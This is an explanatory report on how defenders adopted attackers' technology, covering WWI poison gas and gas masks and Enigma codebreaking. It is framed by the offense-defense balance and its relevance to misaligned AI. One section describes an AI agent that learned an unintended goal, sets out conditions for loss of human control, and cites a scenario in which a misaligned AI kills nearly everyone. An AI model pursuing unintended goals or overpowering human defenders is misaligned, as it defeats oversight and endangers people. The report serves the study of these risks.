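# Historical Cases of Defenders Adopting the Same Technology as Attackers

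## What it means to adopt the attacker's technology

When one side in a conflict gains a new weapon or technique, the other side can often use the same technology, or the science behind it, for defense. Armies did this with poison gas in the First World War, when chemists on each side worked on both the gases and the masks. Air forces did it with radar, and software companies now do it with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search code for flaws. Some defenders made a new attack nearly useless, others accepted small but continual losses, and no country has yet built a defense that would stop a large nuclear missile attack. This record is relevant to researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, because the people whom a dangerous AI system might attack could have powerful AI of their own.

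### Attackers, defenders and the balance between them

The attacker is whoever tries to cause a harm, and the defender is whoever tries to prevent it or limit the damage. One party can be both. An army that attacks with gas, for example, may also need gas masks. The defender and the target can also be different parties. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives the example of a company that buys antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of hostile traffic from another, and depends on outside developers to repair the software it uses. When a target has several defenders, some may have adopted a technology while others have not.

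In this report, a dual-use technology or piece of knowledge is one that can be used for both attack and defense. Many writers use the term more broadly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), for example, applies it to anything with both constructive and destructive uses. The narrower sense is more useful here because a constructive use, such as generating electricity from nuclear power, may not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

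AI fits the narrow sense fairly well. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems are mostly neutral between attack and defense, and that the outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control them. The same system may favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. But they point out that even when both sides use the same technology, exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything that might be weak.

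A countermeasure is a device or tactic that defeats a particular enemy device or tactic, as a gas mask defeats chlorine. A counter-countermeasure, such as a gas that passes through the mask's filter, defeats the countermeasure.

Scholars of international relations compare attackers and defenders using the offense-defense balance, an idea Lohn traces to the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978. The most usable definition comes from Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), which divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to seize territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $100 million on a border and an attacker would have to spend $300 million to break through, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio is better for the defender, and a new weapon that lets the attacker through for $150 million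 cuts it to 1.5.

Most of the conflicts in this report are not about territory, so the definition of the offense-defense balance needs a small extension. Here, the balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to have a given chance of success. This is close to one of two measures that Van Evera (1998) proposed in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. The other measure is the likelihood of conquest when both sides have equal resources. Van Evera also thought that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and so used "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual.

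The balance is hard to quantify. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by six orders of magnitude, and that people also use "the balance" to mean the damage attacks do, the political leverage they give, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is worth having, and thinks it is more useful to ask whether a new technology shifts the balance and in which direction. That seems right for the historical cases too, because we can often see which way the balance moved even when nobody can calculate the ratio, as with a trench in 1915.

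### Three kinds of adoption

Sometimes both sides use the same device. Radar works by sending out radio waves and detecting the echoes, whether a ground controller is using it to find bombers or a bomber's crew is using it to find a city. A defender in this position can copy or capture the device, and by operating its own sets it learns how to disrupt the enemy's.

In other cases, attackers and defenders use the same science to build different devices. The chemistry behind a gas weapon also helps in designing a gas mask, because someone who knows what a gas reacts with has a good idea of what will absorb it. But the defender still has to design the mask, manufacture it for every soldier who might need one, and train them all to wear it, while the attacker needs only enough gas for one stretch of the front.

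Third, defenders may use the attacker's method for the opposite task. The clearest example is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. The search is the same whether the goal is to break in or to make repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that an AI system that helps attackers discover vulnerabilities quickly can also help defenders find and repair them first.

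After the search, though, the attacker has to turn one flaw into a working attack, while the defender has to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get it onto every machine at risk. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats these as different kinds of performance. One AI model might be slightly better at discovering flaws, which helps attackers, while another is better at writing repairs or detecting intruders, which helps defenders. We therefore can't tell who gains from the technology just by knowing that both sides can get it. Defenders also face a constraint that attackers don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard to adopt them in critical sectors, where an error in the defender's own tool could do serious harm.

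### Outcomes, and what decides them

Once the defender has adopted the technology, the attacker's advantage may disappear. Attackers can no longer exploit a software flaw, for example, once every machine running the program has the fix. The advantage may instead shrink to a managed loss rate, a level of successful attacks that the defender accepts because reducing it further would cost more than it saves. A card issuer could stop more fraud by refusing more payments, but past some point turning away honest customers would cost more than the fraud it prevented. Or the advantage may persist, so that the attacker can still do decisive harm even though both sides understand the technology equally well.

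How one classifies a case can depend on how broadly one defines the attack. For example, repairing a vulnerability makes it useless to attackers, but they can still look for others.

Four questions help to explain why defenders in different cases ended up with such different results.

Lead time is the interval between the first effective use of a new attack and the wide fielding of an adequate defense. The defense must be widely fielded because a prototype in a laboratory protects nobody. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. A defense can exist for months without helping businesses that lag like this, which Murphy and Stone describe as "trailing-edge organizations." According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders will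 succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do. The paper also considers countries whose defenders can't get the best AI because of its price, missing infrastructure or another state's export controls.

The cost-exchange ratio measures whether a countermeasure was cheaper than the next attack. It is the amount a defender must spend to cancel each additional dollar of the attacker's spending. If cancelling an extra $1 million of attack takes $3 million of defense, a defender with the same budget as the attacker will fall behind, however good the technology is, but at $300,000 the defender can keep going for as long as the attacker can. The ratio describes the next step in the race, whereas the offense-defense balance describes the total cost of a successful attack, so the two can favor different sides. For example, a fortress may be very expensive to take even though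 each further improvement to it costs more than the gun that defeats it.

Economists who model AI in cybersecurity use a similar figure. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) divides the effect of one more unit of the attacker's investment by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. A result above 1 means the attacker's investment is more effective. The ratio can change as the race goes on. In simple models from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), growing investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

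A defender that can survive some successful attacks doesn't have to stop all of them. Lohn lists the resilience of defenses among the arguments against an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict. The standard arguments for that advantage include the claim that an attacker needs only one success while a defender must stop everything. Which argument carries more weight depends on how much damage one successful attack does. A bank can refund a stolen payment and learn from how the thief took it, but a country that loses its largest cities in an afternoon may have no chance to apply what it learned.

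*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related distinction between reversible and irreversible harm. When harm is reversible, a defense that keeps pace with the attacker can keep losses bounded, but it must keep improving as long as the attacker does. Irreversible harm requires a stronger defense, and the paper's model includes a form of prevention that makes the catastrophic action unavailable however capable the attacker is. A rough everyday equivalent is disconnecting a machine from every network to prevent attacks that need a connection.

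The cases differ in whether the defender knew that the attack existed. Soldiers in a gas cloud know at once that something new is happening, but an army may go on using a broken cipher for years because intercepted messages still arrive as usual. The same problem occurs in software with zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Ignorance also lengthens the lead time, which is measured from the attacker's first success, because the defender may not begin work until much later.

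### Misaligned AI and relative capability

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. An AI can become misaligned without malice, and without any mistake that people would notice during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed there.

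Misalignment differs from loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals will stay controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also control one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree on what level of capability would be enough.

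Part of the difficulty is that "enough" can refer to absolute or relative capability. Absolute capability is what a system can do on a fixed task, such as finding a flaw in a particular version of a program. Relative capability is what it can do compared with whoever is working against it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show how one can rise without the other. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so an ability that few could once afford became affordable to almost anyone. The same fall in cost lets the biggest spenders build even better systems, so latecomers' absolute capability rises but their position relative to the leaders may not improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their advantage for defense, for instance by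 finding vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had helped to design.

The historical cases bear on misaligned AI because, if defenders also use advanced AI, the capability an AI system needs to overpower them depends on theirs. An AI that could defeat every defense of 2020 might fail against defenders whose own systems had found and repaired the same weaknesses. How much the defenders gain depends on the balance between attack and defense. If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources, each unit the defender adds forces the attacker to add three, but if the attacker needs only a tenth, each unit forces the attacker to add just a tenth of a unit. In one version of the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone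 in 2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, answered that a lag of six months might already be too long, and that the defenders' AI would itself have to be aligned.

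## Poison gas and the gas mask, 1915 to 1918

Germany made the first successful large-scale gas attack of the First World War in April 1915. Within eleven weeks every British soldier in France had a mask that worked reasonably well against the gas used in that attack. For the next three years chemists on both sides designed new gases and new masks to stop them. The masks mostly protected soldiers from the new gases until July 1917, when Germany introduced a chemical that could injure people even if they did not breathe it in.

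### The attack at Ypres

By the end of 1914 two lines of trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and infantry who tried to cross the ground between them died in huge numbers. Germany, France and Britain all looked into tear gas as a way to break through, with poor results. When German guns fired irritant shells at British positions in October 1914, the British did not notice. *Through Clouded Eyes* (Cook 1998) reports that they learned of the attack only by reading about it after the war.

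The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed a simpler method, in which German troops would release chlorine, which was readily available, from cylinders in their own trenches and let the wind carry it to the enemy lines (Jones, 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*). Chlorine irritates the lungs until they fill with fluid and the victim cannot take in enough oxygen.

On 22 April 1915, after weeks of waiting for the right wind, German troops north of Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders along a 6 km front and released about 150 tonnes of gas. The French and Algerian soldiers opposite had no protection, and most of them ran. The Germans advanced about 4 km by nightfall, farther than any army had since trench warfare began, and took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. Jones estimates that between 800 and 1,400 people died, and rejects the common figure of 5,000 as Allied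 propaganda.

The Allies had good warning. At least two German deserters had described the plan to the French and shown them the crude masks that German troops carried. British commanders knew of the preparations for several days but assumed the attempt would fail, which was understandable because every gas they had heard of so far had been feeble. As a result, nobody told the men in the trenches what to expect. Cook quotes a Canadian major who said afterwards that they could not picture a gas attack or guess what precautions to take.

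Germany was also unprepared to exploit its success. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted mainly to distract the Allies while he moved troops east to Galicia, and he had no reserves in place to push through the gap. The infantry had orders to take a single ridge, and they advanced cautiously because they were walking behind their own gas. Canadian and Belgian troops held on at the edges of the breach.

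The Germans released chlorine again two days later, this time against the Canadians, whose officers had identified the gas from the green tarnish on their buttons. The officers told their men to urinate on strips of cloth and breathe through them. The Canadians lost close to 6,000 men in three days of fighting and were pushed back, but the Germans did not break through. Further gas attacks in May gained the Germans very little.

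### From wet cloth to charcoal

A mask can clean air by neutralizing a gas or by adsorbing it. To neutralize a gas, the mask uses a chemical that reacts with it and makes it harmless, so the designer has to know which gas to expect. In adsorption, the gas molecules stick to the surface of a very porous material, such as specially prepared charcoal. Adsorption works on a much wider range of gases. British masks relied on neutralization at first and later used both methods.

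The first British gas masks were copies of German cloth masks. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, asked the women of Britain to make them, and Cook reports that they produced 30,000 in the first thirty-six hours. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* explains that workers in industries that handled poisonous gases had already used wet pads before the war, and that naval ships carried them in case seawater got into the batteries and produced chlorine. More than a million pads went to Flanders around the end of April, and British troops began to receive them on 3 May.

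The pads were not very effective. They stopped working when they dried out, turned into a soggy mess when they were too wet, and had nothing to hold them in place. Some soldiers covered their mouths but left their noses exposed, while others tied the pads around their chests.

The Black Veil respirator, issued from 20 May, held a cotton pad in a strip of veiling that tied around the head. Its makers soaked the pad in sodium carbonate, sodium thiosulfate to neutralize chlorine, and glycerol to keep the cotton damp. One staff officer thought the respirator protected well only "in the hands of an expert who had plenty of practice."

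The next mask took less skill to use, so even a frightened man could put it on. A Canadian sergeant had seen German gas troops wearing what looked like flour bags over their heads, and Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, developed the idea into the Hypo helmet, a flannel bag soaked in a similar solution. A soldier pulled it over his head and tucked it in at the neck. It covered the whole face, but it was hot, it stung the eyes, and its window cracked easily.

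Britain issued 2.5 million Hypo helmets in June 1915. Cook writes that every British soldier in France had one by 6 July, while the Australian War Memorial's *'Hypo' helmet respirator* gives the date as 6 June. The lead time for chlorine was therefore six to eleven weeks. Britain was also lucky, because the wind turned against the Germans after 24 May and they made no more cloud attacks on British troops until December.

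German chemists used the interval to prepare phosgene, which is almost invisible and much more poisonous than chlorine. Cook says it is eight times as deadly and Jones says about a hundred times as toxic, so the comparison evidently depends on the measure used. The Germans used it first against the Russians, who warned the British. British chemists added sodium phenate to the solution, and troops began to receive the resulting P helmet in November 1915. The Germans released a mixture of phosgene and chlorine at Ypres on 19 December, so this time the defense had reached the front about a month before the attack.

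The attack still caused more than a thousand casualties. Cook blames most of them on men who put their helmets on too slowly, took them off too soon or tore them off in panic. 1914-1918-online agrees that the helmet arrived in time, but the Western Front Association's *The First Phosgene Attack on British Troops* says the helmets had no treatment against phosgene. Cook's account seems more likely. About 11% of the casualties died, the lowest proportion in any of the five German cloud attacks on British troops between then and August 1916.

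The PH helmet followed that winter. It absorbed phosgene better because it added hexamine, a Russian idea. Wikipedia's *PH helmet* gives totals of around 9 million P helmets and 14 million PH helmets.

The Germans responded by packing more cylinders into a shorter stretch of front, which made the cloud denser. According to Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch*, the gas at Hulluch in April 1916 was so concentrated that it defeated the PH helmet. The British suffered 1,260 casualties, of whom 338 died. The helmet's design could not be improved further, because the cloth could hold only so much solution and adding more of one chemical meant weakening another.

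Edward Harrison, a British chemist, led the work on a mask that drew air through a filter in a separate box instead of one worn over the face. According to Jones's *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*, Harrison needed forty-nine attempts to find a formula for granules that were hard and still worked. The first version, the large box respirator, went to 200,000 gunners and machine gunners between February and June 1916, but it was too bulky for the infantry.

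The small box respirator was the compact version. A soldier carried a metal box of charcoal and chemical granules in a satchel on his chest and breathed through a rubber tube connecting the box to the facepiece. The charcoal adsorbed a wide range of gases, and the granules neutralized others. If the enemy introduced a new gas, the makers could change the contents of the box and keep the rest of the mask. Soldiers began receiving the respirator in August 1916, and within five months every man at the front had one.

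Events before and after the introduction of the small box respirator suggest how much it mattered. In the five cloud attacks between December 1915 and August 1916, British army doctors counted 4,204 gas casualties, of whom 24% died. Cloth helmets were already protecting most soldiers, and in three of those attacks the gas injured about 4% of the troops involved and killed fewer than 1%. Once the small box respirator was in general use, the Germans stopped sending gas clouds against the British, but they kept sending them against the French, whose masks they probably thought were worse, for almost another year.

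Masks also had to go on quickly, fit well and be kept in good condition. The British drilled their troops to put the respirator on in under six seconds, and from 1916 gas officers checked the masks and their fit. One inspection of 1,082 small box respirators found that a quarter were damaged and would have given only partial protection or none.

Britain adopted gas as well as the gas mask. German planners had believed that Allied industry was too weak to respond in kind, although Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would copy the weapon, since the wind usually blew toward the German lines. The British released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after the German attack at Ypres. The wind was unfavorable and the German defenders had masks. In the first three days the gas caused 2,639 British casualties, seven of them fatal, and there were no reports of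 German deaths from it.

### Mustard gas

Once both armies had good filters, attackers tried to get around them. Gas shells, which became common in 1916, landed quietly and could catch men before they had their masks on. The British Livens projector threw hundreds or thousands of drums of gas at once, producing a cloud so sudden and dense that it sometimes overwhelmed German filters. The Germans copied the projector. They also fired "Blue Cross" shells, whose contents were meant to pass through the filter and make the wearer sneeze until he pulled off his mask, but the small box respirator kept the contents out.

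Mustard gas worked where these had mostly failed. It is an oily liquid that shells scatter as droplets, which evaporate slowly. It harms the eyes and lungs, as other gases do, but it also soaks through clothing and blisters the skin, so even a perfect mask would have left most of the body exposed.

Mustard gas also undermined the drill that made masks useful. The smell was faint and the symptoms took hours to appear, so soldiers did not know when to put a mask on or when it was safe to take it off. *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas* (Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, 1920) described 67 of the first patients. Of the 53 who had used their masks, most believed they had taken them off too soon. Forty-nine of the 67 had skin injuries, which appeared on average almost four days after exposure.

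The Germans first used mustard gas on the night of 12 July 1917, when they fired 50,000 shells into Ypres. In three weeks the British suffered 14,276 gas casualties, more than in all the earlier gas attacks combined, and nearly 500 deaths. From that July until late November 1918, British casualty clearing stations, the medical units behind the front, admitted 160,970 gas casualties, of whom 1,859 died. This 1.2% fatality rate excludes anyone who died before reaching a station. Mustard gas accounted for 77% of the victims.

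The fall from 24% to 1.2% was partly a success for the mask, because the respirator protected the lungs. But mustard gas was also a different kind of weapon, which mainly put people in hospital rather than killing them. The British found that recovery took 46 days on average. Together, these figures imply that mustard gas kept roughly 11,000 British soldiers out of action on an average day. At one point in 1918, the number in hospital reached about 30,000.

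Nobody found an equivalent of the gas mask for the skin before the war ended. Troops spread bleaching powder on the ground, washed, changed their clothes and learned to avoid contaminated places, which helped a little. The Allies made their own mustard gas within about a year. This let them do the same harm to the Germans, who were short of replacement uniforms, but it did not protect their own side.

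### Russia

By the time the British were losing men to a gas that masks could not fully stop, the Russians had been losing them for two years to gases that a mask could block. Budko and Ivanovskii's *Use of chemical war gases at the Russian-German front* counts 9,100 people poisoned and 6,000 dead in the first chlorine attack on Russian troops, on 31 May 1915, more than five weeks after Ypres.

Russia probably suffered badly from gas, but its total gas casualties for the war are uncertain. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Gas Warfare History* (2013) gives 56,000 Russian soldiers killed by gas and 419,340 injured. Historians dispute such numbers, and the death figure is three times Jones's estimate of about 18,000 gas deaths in all armies. 1914-1918-online leaves Russia out of its casualty table, which covers only countries with dependable data.

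Russia's problems with gas masks lay in manufacture and administration, not chemistry. Its chemists had given the British hexamine, and one of them, Nikolay Zelinsky, proposed a charcoal filter in 1915. *Russian local government during the war and the Union of Zemstvos*, a history of the association of local councils that supplied many of the army's masks, shows these problems. The Union began making wet gauze masks all over the country, found that the work needed too much skill, and moved it to one Moscow workshop with 270 sewing machines, which made about 20,000 masks a day. In June 1915 the British had issued Hypo helmets at about four times that rate.

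By the autumn of 1915 the Union knew that its mask protected against little except chlorine, and it proposed a dry one. Officials in Petrograd did not want to pay for it or to replace the masks already in use. The Union campaigned for it through public lectures and newspapers, and the government gave way only in April 1916. The mask it approved, a tin of Zelinsky's charcoal attached to a rubber facepiece, was similar in principle to the small box respirator, which the British had not yet begun to issue. Russian factories eventually made about 5 million, and according to *Zelinsky-Kummant gas mask*, casualties then fell sharply. But poor transport and distribution kept masks from many of the troops who needed them, and those who had masks did not always use them properly.

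### Whether gas failed

In a chapter of *The poisonous cloud* (1986), L. F. Haber, a historian and the son of Fritz Haber, concluded that gas was a failure. It did not produce a decisive breakthrough at Ypres or Loos, the weather made it unpredictable, and respirators reduced its effects. He acknowledged a few tactical successes, such as Caporetto in October 1917, where the Germans saturated low-lying Italian positions with phosgene and then advanced much farther than they had at Ypres. Jones's death toll of 18,000, less than 0.2% of battlefield deaths, also supports Haber's conclusion.

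Palazzo, in *Seeking Victory on the Western Front*, argues that gas was a much more efficient weapon than earlier historians had suggested and was important to the British army's tactical success. One reason to agree is the effect of masks on their wearers. Cook cites an estimate that a mask cut a soldier's fighting efficiency by about half. The eyepieces fogged, orders were hard to hear, and any exertion was exhausting. After a British gas bombardment at Arras in 1917, a German commander reported that his men's masks had protected them completely, but that wearing them for many hours had considerably reduced their resistance. The gas had also hurt the horses, so ammunition was not getting through.

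Attackers could therefore benefit from gas even if none of it passed through a filter. Penetrating a small box respirator took an enormous number of shells, but making everyone in the area put one on and keep it on took far fewer.

The armies' own choices also count against Haber. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition the Germans fired, 35% of the French, 25% of the British and 20% of the American, and all four armies planned to use more in 1919. They could have been mistaken about how well gas worked. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas troops, had no evidence about the effects of more than half of their attacks, and much of the evidence he did have came from prisoners and deserters. But generals whose own troops were gassed also seem to have thought it worked. In April 1918, just after 1,400 of his men were gassed, the British commander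 Henry Rawlinson wrote to ask when he could have mustard gas shells.

Haber and Palazzo disagree less than they seem to, because Haber mostly asked whether gas won battles and Palazzo asked whether it helped the army using it. Sheffield (2021), in *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, partly agrees with both, calling gas a disappointment as a war-winner but giving it a significant role in the Allied victory of 1918. The mask took away the advantage Germany had at Ypres, when a cloud of chlorine could empty a trench. Attackers kept a smaller advantage because they could still make the other side wear masks day after day, and mustard gas then increased that advantage.

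Jones thinks that armies did not use gas on the battlefields of the Second World War because other weapons had become more effective. That may be right for Europe, where the main powers stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other. Japan, however, used chemical weapons in occupied China from 1937, so at least one army still thought them worth using against some opponents.

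## Codemakers and codebreakers, 1919 to 2026

Codebreaking, unlike a gas attack, can go unnoticed for years. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each read many of the other's naval messages, and each was slow to suspect that its own were being read. Computers later gave codemakers a large advantage over codebreakers. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that advantage depends on.

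A cipher turns a readable message into an unreadable one according to a secret setting, the key. Codemakers are the defenders here and codebreakers are the attackers, so the British who read German messages count as attackers even when Britain was fighting for survival. Both jobs need the same knowledge, and governments have often put them in one office. In 1919 Britain merged the codebreaking sections of its army and navy into the Government Code and Cypher School, which later became GCHQ. It was publicly responsible for advising on British ciphers, but it also secretly studied foreign ones.

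### How Enigma enciphered a letter

The German engineer Arthur Scherbius applied to patent the Enigma machine in 1918 and tried to sell it to businesses. The German navy adopted a version in 1926, and the army followed in 1928.

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. When the operator pressed a key, the rightmost of three rotors turned one step. Current then ran from the key through a plugboard, which swapped some of the letters in pairs, and through the three rotors. Each rotor had 26 contacts on each side, joined by scrambled wiring, so it replaced the letter with another. A reflector at the far end sent the current back through the rotors by a different path and through the plugboard again, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. Pressing the same key again usually lit a different lamp, because the rotor had moved. The right-hand rotor moved the middle one once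 per full turn, and the middle one moved the left-hand one, like the wheels of an odometer.

The receiver set an identical machine to the same starting position and typed in the ciphertext, and the lamps spelled out the message. This worked because the reflector joined the letters in pairs, so if A lit Q at a given position, Q lit A. The reflector also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, which codebreakers later used against the machine.

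By the start of the war, a German army operator could choose and order three rotors from a set of five in 60 ways. The rotors had 17,576 starting positions, and ten cables could connect the plugboard in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplied together, these give roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about five million years.

### How Poland and Britain broke it

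In late 1932 Marian Rejewski, a young mathematician in the Polish cipher bureau, worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine's rotors without having to try every possibility. He had help from documents that Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher office, had sold to French intelligence.

Rejewski also exploited a German precaution against transmission errors. Each operator picked three letters as the starting position for his message and enciphered them twice, using a setting that everyone shared that day. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter. Suppose one message had A in first place and F in fourth, another had F and K, and a third had K and A. Then A, F and K formed a closed cycle of three. With enough messages, Rejewski could sort the whole alphabet into such cycles. He proved that the plugboard changed which letters were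 in a cycle but not how long the cycles were. The lengths depended only on the rotors, so for this part of the problem he could ignore the plugboard, which then had six cables and about 100 billion possible arrangements.

In the mid-1930s the Germans used only three rotors, which could be placed in 6 orders and set to 17,576 positions, for a total of 105,456 cases. The Poles built a device called the cyclometer to catalog the cycle lengths for every case. The catalog took more than a year to compile, but with it they could find a day's setting in about 15 minutes.

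The Germans did not know about the catalog, but they made it useless in September 1938 by changing the procedure for starting positions. Within weeks the Poles had designed the *bomba*, a motor-driven machine that combined the workings of six Enigmas and ran through all the positions for one rotor order in about two hours. In December the Germans issued two more rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles now needed ten times as much equipment, which they could not afford. In July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, they gave their methods and replica machines to Britain and France.

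Alan Turing, at the British codebreaking center at Bletchley Park, expected the Germans to stop enciphering the starting position twice, and in May 1940 most of them did. His machine, the bombe, relied instead on a crib, a guess at part of the message. Germans sent many routine reports in the same stiff phrases, so codebreakers could often guess well. A codebreaker slid the guessed words along the ciphertext and crossed out every alignment in which a letter matched itself, because Enigma could not encipher a letter as itself.

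The surviving alignment gave a list of links between letters. For example, E became R at the fifth letter and R became T at the ninth. The bombe connected dozens of sets of rotors in the pattern of these links. At each rotor position, it tested a possible plugboard partner for one letter by tracing the consequences around the circuit. If they included a different partner for the same letter, the guess was wrong. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician, added a circuit that traced many more of these consequences at once. Because this method removed the need to try every plugboard setting, the machines had only about a million cases to test. A bombe needed around twenty minutes for one rotor order. By 1945 Britain had about 200 bombes, and the US Navy had more than a hundred faster ones.

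The German navy was more careful. It had eight rotors to choose from and a better way of hiding the starting position, and Bletchley could not read its messages regularly until 1941, after British sailors had captured key lists and codebooks. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor, and for ten months Bletchley could read almost nothing they sent. Sailors from the destroyer HMS Petard took codebooks from a sinking U-boat, U-559, and two of them drowned inside it. Those codebooks allowed Bletchley to start reading the messages again in December.

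### What each side failed to notice

Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected several times that the Allies were reading his signals. Each time, the naval communications staff investigated and told him that Enigma was secure. Enigma seemed to have too many settings for an enemy to try them all, and radar, direction finding, aircraft and spies could each explain the loss of a submarine. Some German experts understood that an enemy could break Enigma in principle but thought that nobody would build enough machinery to do it. Ratcliff (2006), in *Delusions of Intelligence*, also blames the way Germany divided its codebreaking among rival agencies, which left no office with both the skill and the authority to test German ciphers properly.

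Britain worked to keep Germany confident in its cipher machines. It gave the decrypted messages, which it called Ultra, to a small number of commanders and restricted how they could act on them. For example, before attacking an Axis convoy in the Mediterranean that they knew about only from Ultra, the British would send an aircraft over it so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. These rules meant giving up some opportunities, but they prolonged the advantage. The German navy had already added a fourth rotor to its machines, and it could have changed them again if it had learned the truth. The secret lasted until the 1970s.

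Meanwhile the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, was reading British messages. The Royal Navy mostly used codebooks. A clerk looked up each word to find a number, then added digits from a long printed table to disguise it. If two clerks used the same stretch of the table, a codebreaker could subtract one message from the other and the added digits would cancel. Such reuse became more frequent as a navy sent more messages.

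In 1941 Britain, the United States and Canada began using a codebook called Naval Cypher No. 3 for Atlantic convoys. From February 1942 Germany's B-Dienst read a large part of the traffic, at its peak perhaps 80% of the messages it intercepted, though often too late for the U-boats to act. Bletchley lost the ability to read the U-boats' Enigma messages in February 1942 as well. In March 1943 decrypted Allied signals helped U-boats sink 22 merchant ships from convoys SC 122 and HX 229.

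Bletchley eventually found the leak by reading Enigma, because some orders to U-boats contained information that could only have come from Allied messages. The ten months in 1942 when Bletchley could not read the U-boats' Enigma messages probably delayed the discovery. The Allies replaced the cipher in June 1943, about sixteen months after the B-Dienst had broken into it. Germany had no such evidence about Enigma and never replaced it, although Polish and then British codebreakers had been reading some version of it, with interruptions, since 1933.

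Historians disagree about how much Ultra mattered. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought it shortened the war by at least two years. John Ferris, who wrote GCHQ's authorized history, *Behind the Enigma* (2020), considers it important but does not think it won the war. Hinsley's figure depends on a guess about what the Allies would have done without Ultra, so Ferris's more modest claim is easier to defend.

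### Computers and the length of keys

Codebreakers used electronic computers before codemakers did. From early 1944, Bletchley Park used Colossus, one of the earliest electronic computers, against a teleprinter cipher that the German high command used to communicate with its armies. Over the following decades, however, computers helped codemakers more than codebreakers.

Cryptographers measure the length of a modern cipher's key in bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of brute force, which means trying each key in turn. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key takes a little over nine days.

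A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The same machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need about 120 million years.

This takes the codemaker very little extra computation. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most commonly used cipher, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires 40% more computation from the defender but multiplies the work of a brute-force attack by 2¹²⁸. The cost-exchange ratio for brute force is about as favorable to the defender as it can be, and faster computers improve it further by making longer keys practical.

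But brute force is the slowest way to break a cipher. The German army's wartime Enigma had the equivalent of a 67-bit key, eleven bits longer than the one the foundation's machine searched for, yet the bombes had to test only about a million cases. A long key helps only if the cipher has no shortcut, and codemakers usually can't prove that it has none, so they test it by letting good codebreakers try to break it for years.

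### DES and the attack that IBM kept secret

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that banks and other civilian users could rely on. IBM submitted one, and in 1977 the bureau adopted a version of it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, advised on the design.

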